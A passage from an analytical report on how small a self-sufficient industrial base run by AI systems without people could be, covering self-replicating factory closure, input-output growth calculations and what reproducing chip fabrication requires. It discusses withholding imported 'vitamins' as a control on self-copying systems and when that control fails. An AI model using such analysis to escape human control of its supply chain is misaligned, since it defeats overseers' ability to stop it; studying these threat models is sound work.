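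The appendix uses these assumptions to calculate how fast the factory would have to work. A casting robot would shape a batch of 100 plaster moulds every 52 minutes, or about one mould every 30 seconds. Molten aluminium would fill most of the moulds, and a laser would cut and finish the roughly 10 per cent of parts that needed further work. A third process would deposit metal vapour to make thin sheets, and a fourth would draw molten rock into insulating fibre. The team thought the factory would need only these four of the perhaps 300 distinct techniques in wide industrial use.

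The appendix relies on a plausibility argument that all machines consist of familiar kinds of part, such as bolts, shafts, springs, pipes and seals, so a factory that can make each kind can probably make the machines. But parts of the same kind can need very different precision. A shaft can be the pivot of a gate or a spindle that has to run true to a thousandth of a millimetre, and plaster casting is accurate only to about a tenth of a millimetre on small parts. The general list of parts also includes gaskets, seals and hoses, which on Earth are usually rubber or plastic, and none of the four processes makes rubber or plastic. The appendix suggests that the laser's beam could shape the mirrors for the next laser, but leaves open whether the factory could make and assemble all the laser's parts.

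Electronics received the least attention. The materials list includes the chemicals for making chips, but the parts appendix leaves the chip factory to a separate paper by Zachary. The appendix itself gives only a personal-communication estimate of 7 tons of equipment drawing perhaps 20 kW, while the main report's table lists 3 tons. That table's total of 63 to 146 tons adds up only without the electronics. The design therefore provides little evidence about a base whose main product is chips.

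The team also estimated that running the factory would take about 16 billion bits of computer capacity, and describing it would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. Both figures are small by present standards. They rest on assumptions such as 1,000 words of memory for each valve, and mainly cover routine operation. Mobile robots would have to diagnose burst pipes, jams and explosions, using software that nobody had written.

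For these reasons, 100 tons was not an estimate of the smallest possible factory. Freitas and Gilbreath state that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown". *Realization*, the part of the report that plans further work, states that the minimum size of fully autonomous systems is also unknown, and describes those studied so far as "quite large".

### How imports grow

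Earlier studies of space manufacturing estimated that factories could achieve 90 to 96 per cent closure. The remaining parts, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, would be shipped from Earth as "vitamins". Those estimates were for particular factories that made other products, so they don't establish that a self-copying factory could reach 96 per cent, but they can still be used to work out what would happen if one did.

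At 96 per cent closure by mass, each new 100-ton factory contains 4 tons of imports. If the number of factories doubles *n* times from a single seed, the total is:

imports = mass of one factory × (1 − closure) × (2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1)

| Doublings | New factories | Imports at 90% closure (tons) | At 96% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 124 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 4,092 | 1,023 |
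| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 131,068 | 32,767 |

This works well for a space agency, which gets over 100,000 tons of machinery from 4,092 tons of imports. A base without people has to take the 4,092 tons from a stockpile, and the last doubling uses half of that amount. Raising closure from 96 to 99 per cent would let the same stockpile supply four times as many factories, but that is only about two more doublings. The factories also need imports after growth stops. If each one replaced all its parts every ten years, 1,024 factories at 96 per cent closure would use about 410 tons of imports a year to maintain themselves.

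Philip Metzger, a planetary scientist, later proposed starting with crude machines and raising closure in stages. Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, sees a benefit in leaving closure incomplete, because people could stop a self-copying system from running out of control by withholding its vitamins. That safeguard works only while the system has no large stockpile of vitamins and cannot learn to make them.

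### What a percentage by mass leaves out

Lacking even a tiny share of its materials can stop a factory from making an essential product, and overlooking this is the most serious mistake in reading a closure figure. The lunar factory needs boron as a dopant, an impurity that controls how silicon conducts electricity, and 4 kg would be enough for at least a ton of chips. A 100-ton factory that could make everything except that boron would have 99.996 per cent closure by mass, but it couldn't make its chips without boron or an equally good dopant.

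In the example base, even the accelerators would barely affect the percentage. The base needs 20,000 of them each year. At 3 kg each, they would weigh 60 tons in total, less than one large power transformer.

The percentage also depends on the denominator. Freitas and Gilbreath mention the Tukey Ratio, which is the mass of outside supplies divided by the mass of all the inputs a system needs to copy itself. Four tons of imports are 4 per cent of the mass of a finished lunar factory, but only 0.1 per cent of the mass of its inputs if those include all the soil the factory digs.

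A stricter figure would be based on the item in shortest supply. If the lunar factory processed 1,000 tons of soil a year instead of 4,000, it would get 50 kg of hydrogen a year, about a quarter of the roughly 190 kg it needs for a copy. The shortfall is only 0.14 per cent of the factory's mass, but the factory would have to work for about four years to collect enough hydrogen. Extra time doesn't help with items the factory cannot make at all, so these qualitative gaps need a separate list giving the size of each stockpile and how long it would last.

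Chirikjian discusses a measure called the degree of self-replication, which uses complexity instead of mass. It divides the complexity of the whole system by the complexity of the parts the system starts with. An engineer could measure complexity by the number of components or manufacturing steps, the energy used, or the length of the program that makes the part. Chirikjian suggests that a bacterium might score in the millions because it assembles itself from small molecules, and that physical robots so far might score in the tens or hundreds.

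When the inputs differ greatly in complexity, he recommends dividing by the complexity of the most complex one, because an average can hide it. Suppose a robot assembles a copy of itself from 1,000 simple parts of complexity 1 and one microprocessor of complexity one million. Dividing by the average gives a score of about 1,000. Dividing by the microprocessor's complexity gives about 1, because almost all the difficulty of making the robot is in a part it receives ready-made.

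## Tracing upstream inputs with input-output tables

NASA's team had no parts list for its lunar factory. An analyst can do without one by starting from an existing economy. Governments publish input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The analyst can use these tables to remove what machines don't need, such as restaurants and clothes shops, and see how much of everything else remains.

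The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used it to study how fast American industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

### A three-industry example

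Suppose an economy has only three industries, which make electricity, steel and machines. The table shows what each industry consumes to make $100 worth of its product. The machines row covers parts and tools that wear out within the year.

| Input used up | Per $100 of electricity | Per $100 of steel | Per $100 of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0 | $20 | $10 |
| Steel | $0 | $0 | $50 |
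| Machines | $25 | $10 | $10 |

An order for $100 of machines needs $50 of steel directly and more indirectly. The machine factory uses up $10 of machine parts, and making those parts takes another $5 of steel. The steelworks and the power station also use up machine parts, which contain steel. Each round of orders is smaller than the last, and the total steel needed levels off at $62.50.

Leontief's formula adds up all the rounds at once:

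total output = (*I* − *A*)<sup>−1</sup> × final demand

Here *A* is the table above with each entry divided by 100, and *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The expression (*I* − *A*)<sup>−1</sup> is called the Leontief inverse, and it equals *I* + *A* + *A*<sup>2</sup> + *A*<sup>3</sup> and so on. The *I* stands for the order itself, *A* for its direct inputs, *A*<sup>2</sup> for the inputs to those inputs, and each later term for one step further back. For the three industries it gives:

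| Total output needed | To deliver $100 of electricity | To deliver $100 of steel | To deliver $100 of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $106.25 | $23.75 | $25 |
| Steel | $15.63 | $109.38 | $62.50 |
| Machines | $31.25 | $18.75 | $125 |

The machine industry has to make $125 of machines to deliver $100, because the three industries use up the other $25 as parts.

The same calculation would work for the example base. It needs 20,000 accelerators a year, or 2,500 servers, which would cost about $690 million at $275,000 per server. An analyst could enter that sum as the final demand in a full table and calculate how much each industry would have to produce.

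### The von Neumann growth rate

So far the calculation covers only what industries use up. They also need machines that last for years, and a base without people has to build those too. Suppose that producing $1 of output a year takes $3 of installed machines in the electricity industry, $1 in steel and 50 cents in machine-making. Delivering $100 of machines a year requires the outputs in the last column of the table above, and producing those outputs takes $75 of installed machines for electricity, $62.50 for steel and $62.50 for machine-making, or $200 in all.

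$200 of machines can make $100 of new machines a year. If a tenth of the original machines wear out each year, $20 of the new ones replace them and $80 add to the stock. The stock therefore grows at a continuous rate of 40% a year and doubles in about 1.7 years. This is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output.

For any number of industries, the calculation solves this equation:

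(*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gKx*

The list *x* gives each industry's output, *K* gives the installed capital needed per dollar of yearly output, and *D* gives the part of that capital that wears out each year. The left side is what remains of each product after industries have used some as inputs and replaced worn-out equipment. The right side is the new capital needed to grow at rate *g*. The solution with the highest growth rate also gives the share of total output each industry should produce. If restaurants were added to the three industries above, their share would be zero because the other industries buy nothing from them.

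A positive growth rate means an economy can replace everything it wears out and still have output left over, while a negative one means it shrinks even if it reinvests everything. The calculation therefore tests quantitative closure, provided the table describes the economy in enough detail.

### Binder's calculation for an economy without workers

Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applied this method to the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of online articles. He used the government's latest detailed tables, for 2017, and kept 398 industries. He used separate records for the equipment and buildings that industries own, worth about $27 trillion. He added about $7 trillion for roads, water systems and public power plants, because private industry depends on them.

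He then replaced all human labour with robots and computing, and otherwise left 2017 production methods unchanged. Each industry has to buy computing in proportion to the wages it used to pay, and robot bodies in proportion to its share of physical work. The main assumptions are:

- A robot body costs $30,000 and, working almost continuously, replaces about four full-time workers who each cost $70,000 a year.
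- A server with eight accelerators costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling, power equipment and network, and replaces about 130 workers.
- Robot factories buy roughly what makers of machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment buy, and need the same kind of plant as a car factory.

The figure of 130 workers depends on Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, as do the example base's 1.6 million worker equivalents.

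The growth rate also depends on how many hours a week the equipment runs. A steel mill that runs for longer uses just as much ore for each ton of steel, but needs less machinery for each ton it makes per week. Binder calculated rates for four levels of use. At "full production", plants run at capacity within their existing shifts. At "emergency" utilisation, they run around the clock, as in a war, with realistic pauses for maintenance. At the highest level, they run without any pauses.

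| Use of equipment | Growth rate with free labour (per year) | With robots and computing at assumed costs | At ten times those costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full production | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

The central result is a growth rate of 0.788 a year at emergency utilisation, which would double the economy in about ten and a half months. Binder expects a real robot economy to run its equipment somewhere between emergency utilisation and 168 hours a week.

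Binder writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't significantly affect growth, but in his table it cuts the growth rate at emergency utilisation by about 42 per cent, so that doubling takes 18 months. Needing ten times the computing is also well within the uncertainty, since the top of Carlsmith's plausible range is 100 times his central estimate. Commenting online as djbinder, Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, but he doesn't expect costs to stay that high for long.

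Delays matter more as growth speeds up. In an economy growing at 0.8 a year, materials tied up for two years in an unfinished building produce nothing while the economy more than doubles. Binder assumed an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and doubled the capital needed for mining to allow for poorer ores and a costlier energy supply. These assumptions lowered the growth rate at emergency utilisation to 0.59 a year, or a doubling every 1.2 years. He also calculated lower rates for economies in which people consume part of the output, but a base without people can reinvest everything.

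The method gives similar results for other countries. Binder used international tables with only 45 industries and assumed free labour and current use of equipment. He found growth rates ranging from 0.39 (Germany) to 0.68 (France) for 16 rich countries, with an average of 0.54. He excluded Ireland and the United Kingdom from the average because their data looked unreliable.

None of this is evidence that machines can do the work. Binder assumes that the research needed to create capable AI workers and robots is already finished, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* concedes that economists who expect slow growth may be right if full automation never happens. Binder also says that the articles' technical appendices, which describe how he built the tables, were less polished than the main text and made with heavy help from AI.

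### Which industries remain

An economy growing at its maximum rate would make little for households and a great deal for factories. At Binder's central costs, output would shift as follows:

| Industry | Share of US output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
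| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The six existing industries in the table would grow from about a tenth of output to more than three-fifths. Binder warns against taking the shares literally, because prices would change greatly as the economy reorganised.

Industries that sell mainly to households, such as restaurants, hospitals, schools and clothes shops, would nearly vanish. Some services would survive because factories buy them today, even if machines would not need them. In Binder's analysis, for example, data centres buy what American data-processing firms bought in 2017, including advertising.

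These proportions suit an economy that is growing as fast as it can. Because buildings last for decades, a base that only replaces worn-out equipment needs much less construction and can devote a larger share of its output to accelerators. In the three-industry example, replacement takes $20 of every $100 of new machines. The economy could use the other $80 of machines to grow, or it could use the capacity that would have built them to make something else.

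### Changing the production methods

American factories in 2017 used methods that suited human workers and their wages, so a robot economy would probably change them. Later in the series, Binder reran the calculation with four changes:

- He removed buildings, equipment and services that exist only for people, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs.
- He moved average plants part of the way towards the best plants in their industries.
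- He made equipment cheaper and shorter-lived, because an economy that doubles every year gains little from a machine's twentieth year of service.
- He let industries use more labour and less machinery, since robot labour would cost about 8 per cent of present wages.

Removing what only people need gives a rate of 0.88 a year, and all four changes together give about 1.3 to 1.4, assuming the shortest construction times that Binder thinks robots could achieve. He is most confident about removing what only people need. The limits on how much cheaper designers could make equipment are estimates by the AI model Claude and are not based on measurements.

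Binder also included American production methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as options in the calculation, for 97 industries whose products he considered similar enough to compare. Older factories employed more people but used less machinery per ton of output, which is an advantage when labour is cheap. Adding these methods to the first three changes above raises the growth rate to between 1.7 and 1.8 a year. His overall estimate is between 1 and 2, which means doubling every four to eight months.

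Not all of these variations would help keep the base small. Binder's interview for Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* covers why a fast-growing economy benefits from cheap, disposable infrastructure. A base that only has to survive would do better with equipment that lasts, because it could run fewer factories to make replacements. The older methods are more promising, since they suggest that metals and other basic goods can be made with less machinery than modern industry uses. But in Binder's calculation, only the 2017 economy can make robots and computers.

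### What the tables hide

Input-output tables cannot give a minimum size, because the calculation assumes that every industry can shrink or grow in proportion. The three-industry economy grows at 0.4 a year whether it has $200 of machines or $200 billion. Similarly, *The AI Industrial Explosion* presents its growth rate as valid for any economy that uses the same production methods, including one built from scratch.

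Equipment comes in whole units. Suppose a lithography scanner costs $200 million and lasts 20 years, and the example base needs $5 million of scanners a year according to the table. That would keep half a scanner in service. The base would have to build a whole one, along with the factory that makes scanners, and leave both idle much of the time. For a small base, a total from the tables is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

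The tables also merge unlike products, because they group the millions of things an economy makes into a few hundred categories and measure them in dollars. Binder argues that the categories are detailed enough to follow physical quantities closely. That is reasonable for electricity or steel, but less so for specialised equipment, where one machine can't replace another of equal value. About half of the capital in Binder's data centres consists of semiconductors, and the calculation doesn't distinguish accelerators from microcontrollers for washing machines.

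His data on equipment are coarser still, covering only about 70 industries and about 60 types of equipment and building, so each of the 398 industries gets the average for its broader group. A chip fab, which needs exceptionally expensive equipment, appears to need no more capital per dollar of output than the average electronics factory.

Binder's estimate of the American growth rate is 0.61 with 398 industries and 0.54, about 11 per cent lower, with 45 broader ones. He attributes the gap to averaging industries that need a lot of capital with others that need little. The small difference suggests that the growth rate doesn't depend much on the number of categories, at least over that range. It doesn't show that the economy has every product it needs, because both tables leave out the same products.

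Imports create another gap. Binder treats the United States as a closed economy, which assumes that American factories could make whatever they import by the methods of the nearest American industry. American fabs buy their EUV lithography scanners from the only maker, the Dutch company ASML, but the calculation treats a scanner as ordinary American machinery. The closed-economy assumption holds for the world as a whole, which imports nothing, but it becomes less reliable as the base gets smaller and leaves out more suppliers.

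A single missing supplier can turn growth into decline. Suppose each $100 of machines in the three-industry economy contains a $1 imported bearing. The table includes the bearing under machines, and the calculated growth rate is still 0.4. If the imports stop and the machine industry can't make the bearing, it can't finish any machines. A tenth of the stock still wears out each year, so the true growth rate is −0.1.

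Removing industries that serve households could also cause shortages that the tables don't show. A fab that makes phone chips may also make microcontrollers for mining trucks, and a chemical plant may sell most of its output to paint makers and a little to chipmakers. The calculation keeps only the share of output that the base needs and assumes that the plant can shrink to match, but the base may have to keep the whole plant.

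Binder acknowledges part of this problem. Writing as djbinder, he said he doubts chip production would hold back growth, but that he hadn't investigated in detail and might have missed a bottleneck "hidden within a larger sector". Splitting that sector would help only if someone had data on the equipment and suppliers inside it.

### Counting products, capabilities and firms

Trade records divide industry more finely than input-output tables do. Customs offices around the world classify goods with the Harmonized System, which has more than 5,000 six-digit product codes. But the number of codes is a poor estimate of how many products a closed base would have to make. Many codes cover goods the base would not need, such as wine and live horses, and others each cover many kinds of equipment. Most of the machines in a chip fab, including scanners, etchers and furnaces, share a single code.

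César Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann used trade records to study industrial ability in *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* (2009). They reasoned that a country can make a product only if it has all the capabilities the product requires, such as skills, institutions and infrastructure. Nobody can count these capabilities directly, so Hidalgo and Hausmann inferred them from the diversity of countries and the ubiquity of products. A country's diversity is the number of products in which it is a significant exporter, meaning that the product makes up a larger share of the country's exports than of world trade. A product's ubiquity is the number of countries that are significant exporters of it.

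Suppose one country exports chips, cars and shirts, another exports cars and shirts, and a third exports only shirts. Their diversity scores are 3, 2 and 1. Chips have a ubiquity of 1, cars 2 and shirts 3, so the average ubiquity of each country's exports is 2, 2.5 and 3. The chip exporter sells the most products, and on average the fewest countries export them, which suggests it has capabilities the others lack. Hidalgo and Hausmann refined the scores by repeating this averaging back and forth between countries and products.

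The scores can help a designer find products that are likely to need many rare capabilities, but they don't identify or count those capabilities. They are also based on exports, which differ from what a country is able to make. A country may import shirts because its workers earn more making cars, and it may export a complicated machine after importing most of the parts.

Records of payments between firms come closer to showing individual suppliers. In *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (2022), Christian Diem and colleagues used value-added tax records to study about 92,000 Hungarian firms. They simulated the failure of each firm in turn, assuming its customers couldn't replace it. The failure of any one of 32 firms could affect about 23 per cent of the country's output.

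*Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (2024), a later study by Diem and colleagues, compared a network of about 243,000 Hungarian firms with the same data merged into industries. When shocks of equal size were applied to both, the merged version underestimated the losses by up to 37 per cent. Binder found a smaller effect when comparing data divided into 45 and 398 industries, but that comparison measured long-run growth and did not simulate the loss of a supplier.

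Even these records don't show how many factories a closed base would need. Two firms may make identical bolts when the base needs only one of them, and a single firm may carry out hundreds of separate processes under one tax number. The records also show who paid whom more reliably than what was bought, and they don't trace supply chains beyond Hungary's border.

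## Reproducing chip fabrication

Most of the machines in a chip fab have no use in any other industry, and some are made by only one company. For an industrial base without people, making the first accelerator is therefore much harder than making the next 20,000.

### From blank wafer to finished accelerator

A fab starts with a polished silicon wafer 300 mm across. It makes billions of transistors in the wafer's surface, then builds 10 to 20 layers of metal wiring on top to connect them. For each wiring layer, it etches trenches into an insulating film, fills them with copper and polishes away the excess. A few American, Japanese and Dutch companies supply most of the machines.

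| Step | What happens | Leading machine makers |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | A chamber or furnace lays down a thin film | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International |
| Coating and developing | A "track" machine spreads light-sensitive resist, then bakes and develops it after exposure | Tokyo Electron |
| Lithography | A scanner projects the pattern onto the resist | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
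| Etching | Reactive gas removes the film where no resist covers it | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
| Doping | An implanter fires ions into the silicon to control how it conducts | Applied Materials, Axcelis |
| Cleaning | Gas or liquid strips the resist and any particles | Screen, Tokyo Electron |
| Polishing | A rotating pad flattens the surface for the next layer | Applied Materials, Ebara |
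| Inspection | Optical and electron-beam tools look for defects and misaligned layers | KLA, Hitachi High-Tech, ASML |

Each patterned layer needs its own photomask, a plate that carries the pattern. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, counts about 81 photomasks in a 5 nm process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The *Strategic report* in ASML's 2025 annual report divides the work on a layer into seven steps, so 81 layers take up to 567 steps, not counting polishing and inspection. It describes the whole process as hundreds of steps lasting up to six months, while ASML's guide to chipmaking describes thousands of steps. The difference probably depends on whether each wash and measurement is counted as a step.

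Small errors add up over so many steps. If each of 1,000 steps ruined one wafer in 1,000, only 37 per cent of wafers would survive, so fabs inspect wafers throughout the process. ASML's newest electron-beam inspection machine can reveal problems up to a month and a half sooner than electrical tests on finished wafers.

An accelerator also needs memory, which comes from a different kind of fab. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. They grind memory chips thin, run copper connections vertically through them, and stack 8 to 12 or more on a base chip. A packaging plant then mounts the stacks and the processor side by side on an interposer, a slab that usually contains silicon and carries the fine wiring between them. The plant needs saws, bonding machines and testers, most of which a fab doesn't have.

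*Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry* (Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio, 2025) cites estimates that TSMC does 70 per cent of leading-edge fabrication and that Taiwan has 92 per cent of advanced capacity. AI systems that inherited the world's industry would have most of their best fabs on one island, far from the Dutch factory that makes the lithography scanners.

### What an EUV scanner contains

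The smallest feature a scanner can print follows a simple rule:

smallest feature = *k*<sub>1</sub> × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor *k*<sub>1</sub> covers everything else in the process, and can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. With *k*<sub>1</sub> at 0.3, the main types of scanner compare as follows:

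| Scanner | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury lamp | 365 nm | 0.65 | 168 nm |
| Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

Immersion scanners put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture. Process node names such as "5 nm" don't give the size of any feature on the chip.

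ASML's *Our business strategy* describes a source of 13.5 nm light, which no lamp produces. The source fires laser pulses at droplets of molten tin 60,000 times a second, turning each droplet into a plasma 40 times hotter than the sun's surface. Almost every material absorbs this light, so the scanner works in a near vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. According to the newsletter writer Winston, each mirror has up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. The layers' weak reflections add up to a usable beam, but a mirror still reflects only about 70 per cent of the light. After ten mirrors, less than 3 per cent is left, so the source has to be very powerful.

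ASML's first prototype, in 2010, had a one-watt source. The company reached 250 watts in 2018, enough for 125 wafers an hour, and demonstrated 1,000 watts in April 2025. It needed outside money to make these gains. Winston reports that in 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung paid €3.85 billion for 23 per cent of ASML and put another €1.38 billion into its research.

An EUV scanner has roughly 100,000 parts, and TrendForce, a market research firm, says delivering one takes 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes. TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’* puts the scanner's weight at about 180 tons and its price at about $250 million. ASML says suppliers provide about 80 per cent of its materials and parts. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Cymer in San Diego, which ASML bought in 2013, developed the light source. Other firms supply vacuum equipment, sensors,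 precision bearings and control electronics, according to Silicon Canals. LightSource's *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country* lists Trumpf in Germany as the maker of the laser and VDL in the Netherlands as a maker of vacuum vessels.

ASML reports 5,100 suppliers, probably including many that a base could do without, such as those serving ASML's offices. DHL's *Focus on the details*, a 2018 profile of ASML's logistics, attributes the vast majority of components to 600 suppliers. Six hundred is a better guide to how many factories a base would have to replace, although each of those suppliers has suppliers of its own.

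### Spare parts and service engineers

Scanners need constant maintenance after they are installed. In 2025 ASML made €8.2 billion, a quarter of its €32.7 billion in sales, from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already owned (ASML, 2026). In 2018, when the company was much smaller, DHL counted 2,000 field engineers and 150,000 shipments of parts a year. ASML kept warehouses near its customers' fabs, some with cleanrooms for preparing components, and made about 6,000 engineering changes a year.

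The engineers work in shifts around the clock. One support engineer in Arizona starts each day with a report on the past 12 hours' faults, and specialists in particular modules step in when the first team can't fix a problem. Local staff solve about 95 per cent of problems, but most parts are repaired elsewhere. ASML's *6 ingredients of a robust supply chain* (2023) set a target of repairing only 10 per cent of parts near customers by 2025. A base would therefore need robots to swap lasers and wafer stages, and workshops to rebuild them.

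With that support, scanners last a long time. ASML says about 95 per cent of the systems it sold in the past 30 years are still in use, including nearly all of its PAS 5500 machines, which date from the early 1990s. ASML has needed a special programme to keep the PAS 5500s running until at least 2035, because chipmakers no longer produce some of the electronics, suppliers have ended support, and the engineers who know the machines are retiring. It has had to redesign circuit boards, recover lost documents and reverse-engineer its own products. A base could expect decades of service from inherited scanners, but it would face the same problems with every model it kept.

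### How many wafers the example base needs

The example base has to replace 20,000 accelerators a year, each with one or two large processor dies. The largest die a standard scanner can print in one exposure measures 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². About 60 complete dies slightly smaller than that fit on a wafer.

The number of working dies on a wafer depends on the density of defects. With one defect for every 10 cm², scattered at random, about 44 per cent of 8 cm² dies have none. Designers include spare circuits so that some flawed dies still work, so a reasonable estimate for a mature process is that half the dies are usable. At 30 good dies per wafer, the base needs about 670 wafers a year for single-die accelerators or 1,330 for two-die ones. A fab making 20,000 wafers a month would produce the larger number in about two days.

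Memory takes more wafers than the processors do. An accelerator may have 40 memory dies, in five stacks of eight, or 96, in eight stacks of 12. About 500 memory dies fit on a wafer. If 77 per cent of them work, and each of 12 bonding steps succeeds 98 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent, or 300 dies per wafer, end up in a working stack.

| Part | Number per accelerator | Useful parts per wafer | Wafers a year |
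|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 1–2 | 30 | 670–1,330 |
| Memory dies | 40–96 | 300 | 2,700–6,400 |
| Base chips for the stacks | 5–8 | 300 | 330–530 |
| Silicon interposers | 1 | 16–29 | 690–1,250 |
| Total | | | 4,400–9,500 |

Even the highest total is about 4 per cent of the output of a 20,000-wafer fab. The thousands of other chips in servers, robots and machine tools would add little to this. A wafer holds about 6,800 microcontrollers of 10 mm² each, so 1,000 wafers would supply several million. Even if only one processor die in 20 worked, the base would need at most 13,300 processor wafers a year, less than 6 per cent of the same fab's output.

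### Why a small fab needs nearly as many kinds of machine

The number of machines of each type is:

machines = wafers a year × passes per wafer ÷ (wafers per hour × hours run a year), rounded up

Suppose 20 of the 81 layers use EUV. ASML's current standard EUV scanner handles 220 wafers an hour, so running 80 per cent of the time it makes about 1.5 million passes a year. A fab making 240,000 wafers a year needs 4.8 million passes, or four scanners. The example base needs only 26,600 passes for its processors, which one scanner could finish in about five days. The base still needs that one scanner, a quarter of the fab's number, for 1/180 of the fab's output.

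The same rounding applies to every etcher, implanter and inspection tool. A small fab can drop the duplicates, and some machines can do several jobs if operators change the gases and settings between batches. Sharing machines this way has limits, because metals such as copper ruin transistors if they contaminate wafers during the early steps. Research centres such as Imec in Belgium develop advanced processes on pilot lines that make far fewer wafers than a commercial fab, which is evidence that low output is technically possible. Those lines still depend on the same toolmakers as TSMC.

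A fab with one machine of each type also stops whenever one breaks. A second EUV scanner would guard against that, though both would be idle most of the year. That much idle time would ruin a company, but a base that had inherited its scanners could tolerate it, and could take parts from its surplus machines. It would have trouble only when it had to build a new scanner, because making even one requires nearly all the factories that now make dozens a year.

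### Simpler ways to make chips

Older process nodes are the best-proven simplification. TSMC made Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, on a 12 nm process that uses immersion DUV scanners and no EUV. At Carlsmith's figure of 0.1 PFLOP/s each, matching the example base's 375,000 PFLOP/s would take 3.75 million V100s. If each drew 500 watts, including its share of the server and cooling, the data centre would need 1,900 MW instead of 150 MW. If each lasted five years, the base would have to replace 750,000 a year, which would take 25,000 processor wafers. Comparing chips at the same arithmetic precision would roughly halve these figures.

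So a base could avoid building EUV scanners and keep its computing speed, but it would need six to twelve times as much electricity and many more servers. The 25,000 wafers would take up only a tenth of a normal fab's capacity, although memory could take another 40,000 wafers. Even older processes would require fewer machines. Immersion scanners can print each layer of a 28 nm chip in a single exposure, whereas finer nodes need multiple patterning, which splits one layer into several exposures and etches.

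Electron-beam writing needs no photomask, because a computer steers the beam across the resist. It can draw finer lines than EUV, but very slowly. The time per layer is the charge the resist needs divided by the current in the beam. A typical resist needs about 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre. Covering half of a 300 mm wafer takes about 10,600 microcoulombs, which a single beam of 10 nanoamperes would take 12 days to deliver. Machines that write photomasks have about 260,000 beams with a combined current of around one microampere, which would cut the time to three hours.

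Three hours a layer is far too slow for TSMC. The Dutch company Mapper spent years trying to build a fast enough machine and went bankrupt in 2018. The example base could work at three hours a layer, because its 26,600 fine-layer passes would need only nine such machines. Even at 100 kilowatts each, they would use less than a megawatt in total. The finest patterns need a higher charge, perhaps three times as much, to avoid random gaps, which would raise the number of machines to about 27. The base would also have to make the machines, including the chip that steers the beams, which has its own electronics.

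Japan's Minimal Fab system uses machines about 30 cm wide to process wafers half an inch across. AIST, a national research institute, led its development. Sealed containers carry the wafers between machines, so the building needs no cleanroom, and a maskless exposure tool draws features of around a micrometre or somewhat less. The system suits sensors, power devices and simple controllers. It can't make the processors above, since a 26 by 33 mm die is bigger than the wafer. Its designers aimed for about a minute per processing step, so a full line with no queues might finish up to 500,000 wafers a year, each holding one chip of about a square centimetre. These chips waste power, because their 5-volt circuits use about 39 times the switching energy of 0.8-volt circuits with the same capacitance. This hardly matters in a motor controller, because the motor uses far more power.

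In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an amateur, made a chip with 100 transistors in his parents' garage in New Jersey, using second-hand equipment. Its features were about 10 micrometres wide, the same size as those on Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, which had 2,300 transistors. Matching the transistor count of an accelerator with 100 billion would take 43 million 4004s. Together they would take up more than 500 square metres of silicon, draw about 20 MW at half a watt each, and run at less than a thousandth of the accelerator's clock rate. A base with the necessary wafers and chemicals could use methods like Zeloof's to restart its supply of basic control circuits, but not its supply of computing power.

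### East Germany's megabit chip

In September 1988 the state-owned Carl Zeiss company in Jena presented East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, with samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Western export controls barred the country from buying advanced chip equipment, so it had spent billions of marks on its own chip industry, and the Stasi, its secret police, had obtained Western machines and designs. Toshiba was already mass-producing megabit chips, but East Germany never mass-produced them before reunification in 1990.

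East Germany's earlier 256-kilobit chip reportedly cost more than 500 marks to make when the world price was about five. A base without people wouldn't have to match world prices, but it would still have to supply the labour, equipment and extra wafers that such a gap represents. East Germany had 16 million people and a famous optics industry, yet it made far too few chips and relied on smuggled imports even for those.

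### China's programme up to late 2026

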